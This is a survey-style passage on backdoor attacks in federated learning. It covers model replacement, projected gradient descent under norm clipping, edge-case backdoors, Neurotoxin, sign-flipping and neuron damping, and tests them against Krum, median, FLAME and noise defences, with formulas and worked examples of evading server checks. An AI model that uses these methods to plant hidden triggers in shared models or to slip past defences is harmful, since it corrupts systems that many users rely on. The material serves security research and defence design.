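# Stealthy backdoor attacks on federated learning and how they depend on how often attackers take part

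## How federated learning samples clients and how a backdoor gets in

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners, such as phone users, hospitals or separate companies. A central server keeps the shared model, called the global model, and the devices or organisations that hold the data are its clients. Clients train the model locally and send back changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Google uses federated learning to improve word suggestions on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple uses it for Siri and its QuickType keyboard (Lachnit and Karame, 2025, *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*). Because the server never sees the private data, it cannot check what a client trained on. In a backdoor attack, a malicious client exploits this to make the global model give an answer of the attacker's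 choosing on certain inputs and behave normally on all others.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server samples a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each sampled client trains it on local data and returns an update: the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received. The server averages the updates, counting clients with more data more heavily, and adds the result to the global model. The step that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) give in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* amounts, for $m$ sampled clients, to

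$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(p_1\,\Delta w_1 + \dots + p_m\,\Delta w_m), \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + \dots + n_m}$$

Here $w$ is the global model the server sent out, $\Delta w_k$ is the update from client $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of examples the client trained on. The weight $p_k$ is the client's share of the examples in the round, and $\eta$ is a step size the server sets.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight of 0.50 and the server samples three clients. Client A has 50 examples, and training on them moves the weight up by 0.04. Client B has 30 and moves it down by 0.02. Client C has 20 and moves it up by 0.10. With $\eta = 1$, the server adds 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.034, so the new global weight is 0.534.

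The formula doesn't limit what C can send. An update of +1.00 from C would put the weight at 0.714. C could also lie about how much data it has. If it claimed 920 examples, its share of the average would rise from 20% to 92%. For this reason, some researchers, including Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *BackFed*, give every sampled client the same weight. This stops C from gaining influence by lying about its data, but it doesn't prevent an oversized update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted average withstands even one malicious participant, because a participant who knows the other contributions can calculate the update that produces whatever result it wants. Model replacement uses the same algebra to scale up an update so that the attacker's model survives the averaging.

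Most clients do not take part in most rounds. McMahan and colleagues sampled only a fraction of clients per round because adding more brought diminishing returns beyond a certain point, and because phones are available only when they are charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Sun and colleagues describe a realistic phone deployment as having ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 sampled per round. One person's messages or photographs do not represent the population's, so honest updates vary a good deal in size and direction, and the server has to distinguish malicious updates from this normal variation.

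### What counts as a backdoor

The simplest kind of backdoor uses a pixel pattern as its trigger, which someone has to add to the image. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied ordinary, centralised training. They added marked images with false labels to the training data of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The trained network classified clean digits accurately but misclassified any digit with a small mark, such as an "x", in the corner. In a second experiment, the trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. It made a street-sign detector report a speed limit, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

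A semantic backdoor needs no such tampering. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attacker trained on 27 of the set's 30 green cars, labelled "bird", and the other three were kept for testing. The global model then classified green cars as birds while maintaining its accuracy on the main task. Anyone's photograph of a green car sets off such a backdoor. Only malicious clients held images of green cars, however, which favoured the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that if honest clients hold similar images, the attack still succeeds but the backdoor fades faster. Sun and colleagues let honest clients keep correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, and training on those examples moves the model back towards the correct labels.

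Poisoning that only lowers accuracy is cruder than a backdoor. An operator eventually notices it because the model stops improving (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021, *RoFL*). Gu and colleagues cite an intermediate case, an earlier attack on collaborative training that poisoned 10% of the data and made the model misclassify one whole class 99% of the time. A routine test on held-out data would expose that attack, but not a model that fails only on green cars, unless the tester had a set of green-car images and checked them separately.

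An attacker can insert the backdoor by altering the training data or the update. In data poisoning, the malicious client changes its examples and labels and then runs the prescribed training. In update poisoning, which most papers call model poisoning, it also controls the training procedure and can send any update. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious clients to reach 50% success by update poisoning and 400 by data poisoning, because averaging cancels most of what a data-poisoned client contributes. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) found in *Attack of the Tails* that data poisoning can still work with an edge-case backdoor, which targets natural but rare inputs. Few honest clients hold such inputs, so few can correct the backdoor.

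### What "stealth" means, and what the server can check

Papers on these attacks use "stealthy" for at least four properties, and an attack can have one without the others.

The most basic test is the global model's accuracy on normal main-task data. The server holds the model, so it can run this test whenever it has suitable data. The test is weak because the attacker also aims to preserve this accuracy.

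Another is an update of ordinary size. Size here usually means the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries. A server that receives individual updates can easily compute it.

An update may also point in an ordinary direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so an update can pass a size check and fail a direction check. The server can compute it as easily as length, but has to decide how much deviation to tolerate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that federated learning is meant to learn from unusual data, so the server must tolerate a lot of deviation. Wang and colleagues add that filters that catch attackers also exclude honest users with diverse data.

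Attackers can also use a trigger that people do not notice. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes one method, pixel blending, which mixes a pattern faintly into the image at a chosen ratio. In ordinary machine learning, this helps poisoned images escape notice when someone inspects the training set. In federated learning, the server has no training set to inspect, so a faint trigger mainly helps hide the attack from people who see the input when the model is in use. A trigger that already looks ordinary, such as a green car, does not need to be hidden from them.

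Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, prevents most of these checks. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a basic version in which every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the three updates from before, in hundredths (+4, −2 and +10), are weighted equally and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 81, and B and C share 15. A adds both its masks and sends 22. B subtracts 37, adds 15 and sends 76. C subtracts both its masks and sends 14. Each message looks random, but together they add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the true total. If C had submitted +40 instead, it would have sent 44, and the server could not have told from that message that the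 update was unusually large.

Under secure aggregation, the server can still test the accuracy of the global model, but it cannot measure the length or direction of any one update. It can still enforce a limit on length in a system built by Lycklama and colleagues, where each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that its update is within the limit without revealing the update. *Armadillo* (2025), a more recent design with similar checks, calls such limits a "highly pragmatic first line of defense" but concedes that more sophisticated attacks evade them. Lycklama and colleagues judge that rules that compare updates with one another would add prohibitive overhead if run on encrypted updates.

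### The standard defences

Four server-side rules recur throughout this literature.

- **Norm clipping** shrinks any update longer than a bound $M$ to length $M$ and leaves shorter ones alone; in symbols, it divides $\Delta w$ by $\max(1, \|\Delta w\|/M)$. With a bound of 0.10, client C's update of +1.00 becomes +0.10.
- **The median**, which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses as an aggregation rule, replaces the average separately for each weight. For updates of +0.04, −0.02 and +1.00 it gives +0.04, however large C makes its contribution.
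- **Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each of $n$ updates by adding up its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of attackers to withstand. It accepts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, so at least five updates for a single attacker.
- **Multi-Krum** averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Practitioners prefer it to Krum, though the first proof of its robustness came only with Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

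The original guarantee for Krum assumes that honest contributions all come from the same distribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that federated clients' data differ by design, so the guarantee does not apply to federated learning.

### Measuring success

Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered or targeted test inputs that the global model labels as the attacker wants. Researchers can choose which inputs to test and whether to report the peak rate or an average. For the car backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues computed the rate on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs. In one of Dao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which used a defence called robust learning rate, the rate peaked at 100% but averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

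Lifespan measures how long the backdoor outlives the attack. Dao and colleagues count the rounds after the attack stops for which success remains above a threshold of 50%. Lachnit and Karame give a formula,

$$\text{Span}_\gamma = \max\{t : \text{ASR}(t) > \gamma\} - t_0$$

where $\text{ASR}(t)$ is the attack success rate at round $t$, $\gamma$ is the threshold and $t_0$ is the round in which the attack ends. This picks out the last round above the threshold, even if success dipped below it in between. The two definitions agree for a backdoor that fades steadily. They can come apart when it fades and returns, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw roughly that pattern on CIFAR-10, where success dropped after the attack and then climbed again as honest training continued.

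### Four ways to schedule the attacker

In a real system, the attacker controls some share of the clients and has to wait for the server to sample them. In experiments, researchers choose how the attacker's clients get selected, and they have used four designs.

In the **every-round** design, each round includes at least one malicious client, so there is never a round of only honest updates that could undo the damage. A **fixed-frequency** schedule includes one attacker every $f$ rounds. Sun and colleagues set $f = 1/(\epsilon m)$, where $\epsilon$ is the attackers' share of all clients and $m$ is the number of clients sampled per round. In their experiments, which sample 30 clients per round, one attacker every ten rounds corresponds to an attacker share of 0.33%. A **random-sampling** schedule fixes a pool of compromised clients and samples clients at random, so several attackers may appear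 in one round and then none for many rounds. In a **single-shot** attack, the malicious clients take part in only one round, usually with a scaled-up update.

The same trigger can look strong under one design and weak under another. Dao and colleagues tested one pixel pattern on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who controlled 10% of the clients, and obtained these attack success rates:

| Server's rule | Single-shot | Random-sampling |
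|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

Clipping works against a single-shot attack because the attack depends on a scaled-up update, and clipping removes the scaling. It does little under random sampling, where malicious updates differ only subtly from honest ones. Krum does worse against the single-shot attack than under random sampling. In this single-shot design, all the compromised clients attack in the same round, so their scaled updates lie close together, and Krum treats closeness as a sign that updates are honest. A paper that tested only one of these settings could therefore recommend either defence, depending on which setting it chose.

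It also matters whether malicious clients take part together. One well-known attack assumes that they do, and has each one train on a different piece of the pixel pattern. When Dao and colleagues sampled these clients at random, the split pattern reached 37.8% on CIFAR-10, against 58.2% for an undivided pattern with the same number of pixels. On a handwriting dataset, it reached 0.2% against 65.2%. When they had the malicious clients take part together, the split attack grew stronger and lasted longer.

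Lachnit and Karame list the designs behind 15 published attacks. Eight use a fixed pool of compromised clients, which normally leaves their participation to chance, and seven have attackers take part at a fixed frequency. In seven of the 15 attacks, an attacker takes part in every round while the attack lasts. Four of these are fixed-frequency attacks, and the other three are fixed-pool attacks in which the server samples every client in every round.

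## Hiding a malicious update by keeping it small

Averaging gives federated learning some protection even when the server has no defence, because each client contributes only a small part of the result. The first attacks to overcome this used very large updates. Servers can scale down large updates, so attackers began to look for backdoors that need only a small one. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar change across the field, from amplifying malicious updates to slightly altering a model's least significant weights.

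### Model replacement

Suppose an attacker trains a local copy of the global model on mislabelled images and obtains a backdoored model, $w^*$. If the attacker simply sends the difference $w^* - w$ and the server averages 30 equally weighted updates, only a thirtieth of that difference reaches the global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out which update would make the new global model equal to $w^*$. Call the attacker client $a$, and set the result of the averaging step to $w^*$:

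$$w^* = w + \eta\,p_a\,\Delta w_a + \eta \sum_{k \neq a} p_k\,\Delta w_k$$

Solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta w_a = \frac{w^* - w}{\eta\,p_a} - \frac{1}{p_a}\sum_{k \neq a} p_k\,\Delta w_k$$

The attacker normally cannot see the other clients' updates, and so cannot calculate the last term. Model replacement leaves it out and sends

$$\Delta w_a = \beta\,(w^* - w), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\eta\,p_a}$$

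With 30 equally weighted updates and $\eta = 1$, $\beta$ is 30. The attacker multiplies its update by 30 because averaging will divide it by 30. The new global model is then $w^*$ plus whatever the honest updates add, so the method works better the more the honest updates cancel one another out.

In the earlier example with a single weight of 0.50, client C held 20% of the examples, so its factor is 5. To move the weight to 0.60, C sends 5 × 0.10 = +0.50. Clients A and B add 0.014 between them, and the weight ends at 0.614, close to C's target. If training has just begun and A and B each send an update of +0.40, they add 0.32 between them, and the weight ends at 0.92, far above C's target.

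Real networks show the same effect. Early in training, all clients are learning the same things, such as common words and basic image shapes, so their updates are similar and add up to a large sum. Later, the updates mostly reflect what is peculiar to each client's data, and they largely cancel. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a word-prediction backdoor planted in the first rounds disappeared quickly, while one planted when the model had nearly converged tended to last. An operator who keeps training a deployed model keeps it near convergence for most of its life, which gives the attacker a long period in which to plant a backdoor that is likely to last.

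The tests of the attack used CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 clients and 10 sampled per round, and next-word prediction, with 83,293 Reddit users and 100 sampled per round. In the single-shot tests, one malicious client took part in one round out of 100. Attack success rose immediately to almost 100% and then declined gradually, with no effect on main-task accuracy. Data poisoning failed to plant the backdoor under these conditions.

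Model replacement also needed far fewer malicious clients than data poisoning in a second set of tests, where the attacker controlled a fixed share of the clients. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. The earlier word-prediction comparison, with 8 malicious clients for model replacement and 400 for data poisoning, comes from the same tests, although the paper's results section puts the data-poisoning figure at 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000.

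Scaling by $\beta$ makes the attacker's update long, but the factor does not have to be exact. In the word-prediction task, full replacement needed a factor of 100, but smaller factors still gave high success with a shorter update. The length also depends on the backdoor. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", which took an update of length 53.3. With the more common ending "amazing", the length fell to 37.3, and with the rarer "palatable" it rose to 89.5. Changing "is" to the less common "tastes" brought it down to 26.7. An unusual trigger with an ordinary answer therefore needs the smallest change to the model.

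### Norm clipping and projected gradient descent

A server that can measure updates will notice one that is 30 times too long. Norm clipping shortens it to the bound $M$ before averaging, so the attacker's contribution to the global model has a length of at most

$$\eta\,p_a\,M = \frac{M}{\beta}$$

whatever factor the attacker used. With a bound of 3 and 30 equal clients, one malicious update can move the global model by no more than 0.1.

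Sun and colleagues also considered a server that discards overlong updates instead of shortening them. They assumed that the attacker knows the bound and never exceeds it, so the two rules have the same effect on the attack. This assumption favors the attacker but is plausible. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that some systems send the bound to every client. If the server keeps it secret, an attacker can estimate it by training a few ordinary models and measuring how long honest updates usually are, since a workable bound can't exclude most of them.

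The attacker's task is then to find a backdoor within a fixed distance of the global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already proposed two ways to do this. In the simpler one, train-and-scale, the attacker trains freely and then stretches or shrinks the update to the permitted length. In the other, constrain-and-scale, the attacker adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{class}} + (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{ano}}$$

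The first term measures the model's errors on both ordinary and backdoor examples. The second measures how abnormal the server's detector would rate the model, for instance by its distance from the global model. A lower $\alpha$ gives more weight to making the model look normal.

A penalty discourages distance without forbidding it. Sun and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which imposes a strict limit, $\delta$. It works as follows:

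1. Starting from the global model $w$, the attacker trains for a while on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples and reaches some model $w'$.
2. The attacker measures the distance between the two models, $\|w' - w\|$.
3. If the distance is greater than $\delta$, the attacker pulls $w'$ straight back towards $w$ until it equals $\delta$. Otherwise $w'$ stays where it is.
4. Training resumes from that point, and the cycle repeats.

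Step 3 is the projection. In symbols, it replaces $w'$ by

$$w + \delta\,\frac{w' - w}{\|w' - w\|}$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the limit is $\delta = 1$. The first stretch of training moves the weights by (3, 4). This move has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the attacker divides it by 5 and keeps (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

This projection is the same operation as norm clipping, but the attacker applies it during training, whereas the server applies it once at the end. Suppose the next training steps add (0.6, −0.8). The total is now (1.2, 0), which projects to (1, 0). A server that clipped the original (3, 4) would have got (0.6, 0.8), a scaled-down version of an update whose backdoor worked only at its original length. PGD keeps adjusting the weights within the limit, so it can find a different change that works better at that size.

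To combine PGD with model replacement, the attacker searches within the smaller distance $M/\beta$ and then multiplies the result by $\beta$. The submitted update has length at most $M$, so clipping does not change it, and averaging scales it back down to the small change that the attacker trained.

### How well clipping worked on handwriting

Sun and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person and 30 clients sampled per round. The backdoor made the model read certain people's 7s as 1s, but the attack did not require it to misread anyone else's. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted handwriting.

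The clipping experiment tested bounds of 3, 5 and 10 on the length of each update, with one attacker taking part in every round. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so even the lowest bound left nearly all of them unchanged. After averaging, the attacker could move the model by up to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round under the three bounds. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it.

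At a bound of 5, however, adding a little random noise to the weights weakened the attack further and did little harm to the main task. The idea comes from differential privacy, which clips updates and adds noise so that no one can infer much about any one person's data. Sun and colleagues used much less noise than privacy requires, but the exact amount is unclear. The text gives 0.025 as the variance, while a figure labels it $\sigma$, the usual symbol for a standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, the noise is about six times as large as if it is the standard deviation.

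At the loosest bound, 10, raising the number of targeted writers from 10 to 50 also made the attack harder. With more targets, a model of limited size has to fit more exceptions without getting ordinary digits wrong, and honest clients hold more examples that contradict the backdoor.

These results, suggesting that clipping is a sufficient defence with little loss of accuracy, come from one small network on an easy task. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier found a worse trade-off in word prediction. With 1,000 clients in a round, the attack remained effective under clipping and noise if at least 50 of them were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Clipping did limit which backdoors the attacker could use, since five of the ten trigger sentences needed updates longer than the bound of 15.

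Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, report a more pessimistic result for clipping on CIFAR-10. One malicious client out of 20, submitting an update of exactly the permitted length, reached a 90% attack success rate. They argue that a bound tight enough to prevent this would make the model much less accurate. Their attacker contributed a twentieth of each average, compared with a thirtieth in the handwriting study.

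Sun and colleagues offered no rule for setting the bound, and papers set it differently. *SABRE-FL* (2025) uses the median length of the clients' updates, which shortens about half of them in every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had rejected a median bound because it made the global model much less accurate. *DOPA* (2025) tests attacks against fixed bounds of 1.0 and 0.1, and against a bound of 1.0 with noise. Fixed bounds mean little outside their own experiment, because the length of an ordinary update depends on the size of the network and on how long clients train.

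### Edge-case backdoors

Sun and colleagues had suggested that PGD might not be the best attack possible under a length limit. Wang and colleagues kept PGD but used it to plant edge-case backdoors, which target rare natural inputs. Formally, a set of labelled examples is a $p$-edge-case set if every input $x$ in it satisfies

$$P_X(x) \le p$$

for some small $p$ above zero, where $P_X(x)$ is the probability of the input among ordinary data. The definition sets no condition on the labels. It leaves out inputs of probability zero because a detector can recognise them more easily as foreign to the data.

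To check that a set of images qualifies, Wang and colleagues passed ordinary images through a trained network and fitted a statistical model to the outputs of its last layer. They then used that model to estimate how likely other images were. Digits from old Swedish church records came out far less likely than those in a standard test set, though people can read both easily.

They built five tasks:

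| Task | Clients | Sampled per round | Rare inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from Swedish church records | "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
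| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word |

For Reddit, the main text lists 100 clients per round, but a table in the appendix lists 10. Training started from partly trained models that were about 78% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 88% accurate on the digits. This suits an attack that depends on honest updates cancelling out.

Wang and colleagues compared three attacks. The first, which they call "black-box", only poisons the training data, using a mixture of ordinary and mislabelled rare examples. The second uses PGD to keep the local model within $\delta$ of the global one and submits the result unscaled. The third uses PGD within a smaller distance and then scales up the result, as in the norm-bounded attack of Sun and colleagues.

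Both PGD attacks submit updates of the same maximum length, so neither can move the global model further than the other in one round. An attacker who doesn't scale the update can search a larger space for a model that works, but averaging dilutes the change, so the backdoor has to build up over several attacks. Scaling the update lets nearly all of the original change reach the global model, but the attacker has to find a backdoor in a much smaller space and needs a good estimate of how many training examples the round's clients hold in total.

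The attacks were strongest when only the attacker had any of the rare examples, and they weakened as honest clients received more of them with correct labels. When the attacker held half of the examples and about 2% of the honest clients shared the rest, the data-only attack was still fairly strong.

### Edge-case attacks against five defences

In their main defence tests, Wang and colleagues used a fixed-frequency schedule, with one attacker taking part every ten rounds. They tested norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. They set the clipping bound to 2 for photographs and digits, and to 1.5 for tweets.

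In the photograph and tweet experiments, both kinds of PGD attack got past all of these defences that they were tested against, once the researchers had tuned the distance limit to the defence. The researchers did not test the scaled version against Krum because scaling would have been pointless: Krum accepts one update and discards the rest, so a malicious update that it accepts is not diluted. For this reason, Krum sometimes made the attack stronger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had predicted this because, near convergence, Krum tends to accept models close to the current global model, and an attacker can deliberately produce such a model.

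The data-only attack gave mixed results. Training on mislabelled images without limiting the update's length usually produces a long update, and both Krum and Multi-Krum rejected it on CIFAR-10. On the tweets, the update was short enough to pass Multi-Krum but not Krum. Clipping and the geometric median only slowed the attack on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor built up over repeated attacks.

The fifth defence was noise. In their summary, Wang and colleagues list noise-based defences among those their attacks withstand, but in their own CIFAR-10 experiment, enough noise did suppress the backdoor. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, and even more on correctly labelled Southwest planes, a loss that an operator might not accept.

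Sun and colleagues had also asked whether larger networks are easier to backdoor, since they have more spare capacity. Wang and colleagues found that they are. Widening the CIFAR-10 network made the data-only attack easier and narrowing it made the attack harder, but smaller networks were less accurate on their main task.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of backdoor. Sun and colleagues showed that a tight bound can defeat a backdoor that honest clients' data contradicts, even when the attacker takes part in every round. Wang and colleagues found that clipping can fail against a backdoor that almost no honest client's data contradicts, with the attacker taking part in only one round out of ten. The second kind is also much narrower, because it affects people who upload a picture of a particular airline's planes or write about a particular director, whereas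 an attacker can add a pixel pattern to any image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such failures would be infrequent and affect few users, but add that the harm could fall disproportionately on small groups.

### What a length limit does not hide

The projection in PGD changes the length of an update but not its direction. In the two-weight example, (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 1. Further training within the limit may change the direction, but the method does not make it more like the direction of honest updates.

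Newer defences therefore also examine direction, including two described by Fenaux and colleagues. FLAME groups updates by cosine similarity, discards the outliers, clips the rest to their median length and adds noise. AlignIns compares each update's direction with that of the global model, then checks whether the signs of the update's largest entries match those in most other clients' updates. Both defences require access to individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

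Attackers can respond to these checks too, though not with PGD alone. The penalty in constrain-and-scale can measure direction instead of distance, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a version based on cosine similarity to the global model. Fenaux and colleagues tested FLAME against an attacker who could read every honest update before submitting. The attacker needed two malicious clients out of 20 to reach a 56% success rate, whereas one client was enough to reach 90% under clipping alone. They also designed an attack on AlignIns but did not run it.

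A small change is also easier to undo. Fenaux and colleagues argue that backdoors which stay close to honest updates pass outlier checks but are weakly embedded, so a server with its own clean data can often remove them by training the finished model a little further on that data. Backdoors that change the model more are easier to detect but harder to remove.

Small updates also slow the attacker down. Let $D$ be the distance from the current global model to the nearest model that contains the backdoor. With one malicious client per attack, each accepted update moves the global model by at most $M/\beta$. Even if the honest updates cancel exactly, the attacker therefore needs at least

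$$N \ge \frac{\beta\,D}{M}$$

accepted updates. With $D = 1$, a bound of 3 and 30 equal clients, that is ten. An attacker who takes part in one round out of ten needs at least 91 rounds to submit ten updates, and one who takes part in one round out of 100 needs at least 901. Honest training in the intervening rounds can pull the model back and raise the number. An edge-case backdoor suffers less from this, because few honest clients have the data to correct it.

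Several malicious clients in the same round can split the malicious change among their updates, since each update may be as long as the limit allows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that five malicious clients among 100, each submitting an update of ordinary length, could together reach 50% attack success in one round. An attacker with only a few clients can rarely count on the server sampling five of them at once. Without clipping, such an attacker could use model replacement and needed the server to sample just one malicious client once, but with clipping the attacker usually has to be sampled many times. Wang and colleagues found that attackers who participated less often took longer to plant the backdoor but still succeeded.

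## Hiding a backdoor in chosen weights, neurons or layers

Projected gradient descent limits how far a malicious update moves the model, but it lets the attacker change every weight. Other attacks restrict which weights change. The attacker ranks the network's weights, neurons or layers and uses the ranking to choose where to put the backdoor. Some of these methods are meant to keep honest training from overwriting the backdoor, and others are meant to get the update past a filter such as Multi-Krum or FLAME. The methods from 2022 to 2024 have mostly been superseded. Newer papers use them as baselines, and their success rates were measured against the defences of their time.

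### Neurotoxin: avoiding the weights that honest clients change

A backdoor fades because honest clients keep training after the attacker leaves. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a backdoor that depends on a single weight. If the main task also uses that weight, every later round has some chance of moving it back, so the backdoor becomes less likely to survive as training continues. A small number of weights are known to account for most of the length of an honest update, so its attack places the backdoor in the other weights, where it should meet little interference.

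The attacker first takes the previous round's global update, $g$, as a forecast of what honest clients will do next. It finds the set $S$ containing the $k$% of weights that $g$ changed most. It then trains on poisoned data, but at every step it deletes the part of its own gradient $h$ that falls on those weights:

$$h_i \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ if } i \in S, \qquad h_i \text{ unchanged otherwise}$$

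In the paper, $k$ is the share of weights that the attacker gives up, because the algorithm masks the top $k$% and $k = 0$ is the ordinary attack in the results, although the text at one point describes the permitted weights as the "bottom-k%".

Suppose the previous round changed six weights by 0.9, 0.05, 0.4, 0.02, 0.7 and 0.1, and the attacker masks the three that changed most, which are the first, third and fifth. If the attacker's own training produces changes of (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2), the attacker keeps only (0, −0.2, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.2). The masked weights account for 99% of the squared length of the previous round's change. If the next round resembles the last, honest training will barely change the three weights that hold the backdoor.

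Masking half the weights in a real network would be too much. Zhang and colleagues found that small masks helped the backdoor last longer, but that it faded sooner with 45% of the weights masked than with no mask.

The mask protects the backdoor from being overwritten, but it doesn't disguise the update and can even make it easier to notice. In the example, masking lowers the cosine similarity between the attacker's change and the honest change from 0.45 to 0.03. No change confined to the three weights the mask keeps could have a similarity above 0.09, because those weights hold less than 1% of the honest change's squared length. In a real network, the effect depends on the size of the mask and on how concentrated honest updates are.

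Zhang and colleagues used norm clipping in all their experiments. In most of them, the server sampled ten clients per round, and one was malicious in each round of the attack. Malicious updates made up 0.2% to 1% of all updates over a training run. The backdoors got past clipping and in most cases lasted two to five times as long as those of the unmasked attack, with no greater loss of main-task accuracy. A detector that flags updates an autoencoder cannot reconstruct also failed to stop the attack on handwritten digits, which the researchers attribute to using real images as poisoned data. Another defence, SparseFed, applies only the largest entries of the combined update, the ones Neurotoxin avoids. It weakened the attack but did not stop it. Zhang and colleagues did not test Krum or FLAME, so the paper provides more evidence about durability than about stealth.

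### Flipping the signs of unimportant weights

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, also look for weights that the main task can spare, but they edit those weights directly. They score each weight by multiplying its latest change by its current value:

$$S = (w_t - w_{t-1})\,w_t$$

A positive score means training is pushing the weight away from zero, which suggests the weight matters for the main task. A negative score means the weight is shrinking towards zero. The attacker picks the lowest-scoring 1% of weights in each layer. A second version of the rule ignores the sign of $S$ and so picks weights that are tiny or have barely moved.

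The two versions can select different weights. Under the first rule, a weight that has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5 scores −0.10, and one that has risen from 0.01 to 0.02 scores 0.0002. The first rule selects the weight that fell because its score is lower, while the second ignores the sign and selects the weight that rose, since 0.0002 is smaller than 0.10. Only the second rule resembles Neurotoxin, which selects weights that honest training changes little.

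The attacker then keeps the size of each chosen weight but sets its sign to match the trigger at the same position. Suppose the trigger has the values (+1, −1, +1) and the chosen weights are (−0.02, 0.03, 0.01). A neuron multiplies each pair and adds the products, which gives −0.04. With the signs matched, the weights become (0.02, −0.03, 0.01) and the sum is 0.06, so the neuron now responds to the trigger. In deeper layers, the attacker compares the neurons' outputs with and without the trigger and flips signs to widen the difference.

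Flipping makes the network sensitive to the trigger but doesn't tie the trigger to a label, and it leaves an update that looks unusual. The attacker therefore finishes with ordinary backdoor training that penalizes distance from the global model. During the flipping stage, the attacker also adjusts the trigger so that the first layer responds to it more strongly.

The tests used random sampling and 20 clients, usually including four malicious ones. A 20% attacker share is high for a phone network. The toughest defence was Bulyan, which selects updates with a rule such as Krum and then requires most of them to agree on each weight. Against it, Fang and Chen had to use the second scoring rule and a heavier distance penalty. After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, attack success was 10% with two malicious clients, 61% with four and 89% with eight. The 10% result is about what guessing would give with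 ten classes.

Sign-flipping added little to this attack's success on CIFAR-10. Under CRFL, a defence that clips the model and adds noise, ordinary backdoor training reached 87% success after 50 rounds. Flipping raised that to 89%, and fitting the trigger raised it to 99%. Flipping contributed more on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes, where success rose from 51% to 71%, and then to 99% with the fitted trigger. Enough noise defeated the full attack but also lowered the model's accuracy by nearly half.

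### Damping the neurons that reveal a backdoor

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain*, observe that a backdoor is a shortcut that relies mostly on a few neurons to turn the trigger into the attacker's label. The weights of these neurons can make the update stand out. The paper's attack, Chironex, finds these neurons and weakens them, which forces the backdoor to spread across others.

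The search works backwards from the output. A neuron with output $a$ counts as influential on a neuron in the next layer, with output $A$, if

$$|w\,a| > |\gamma\,A|$$

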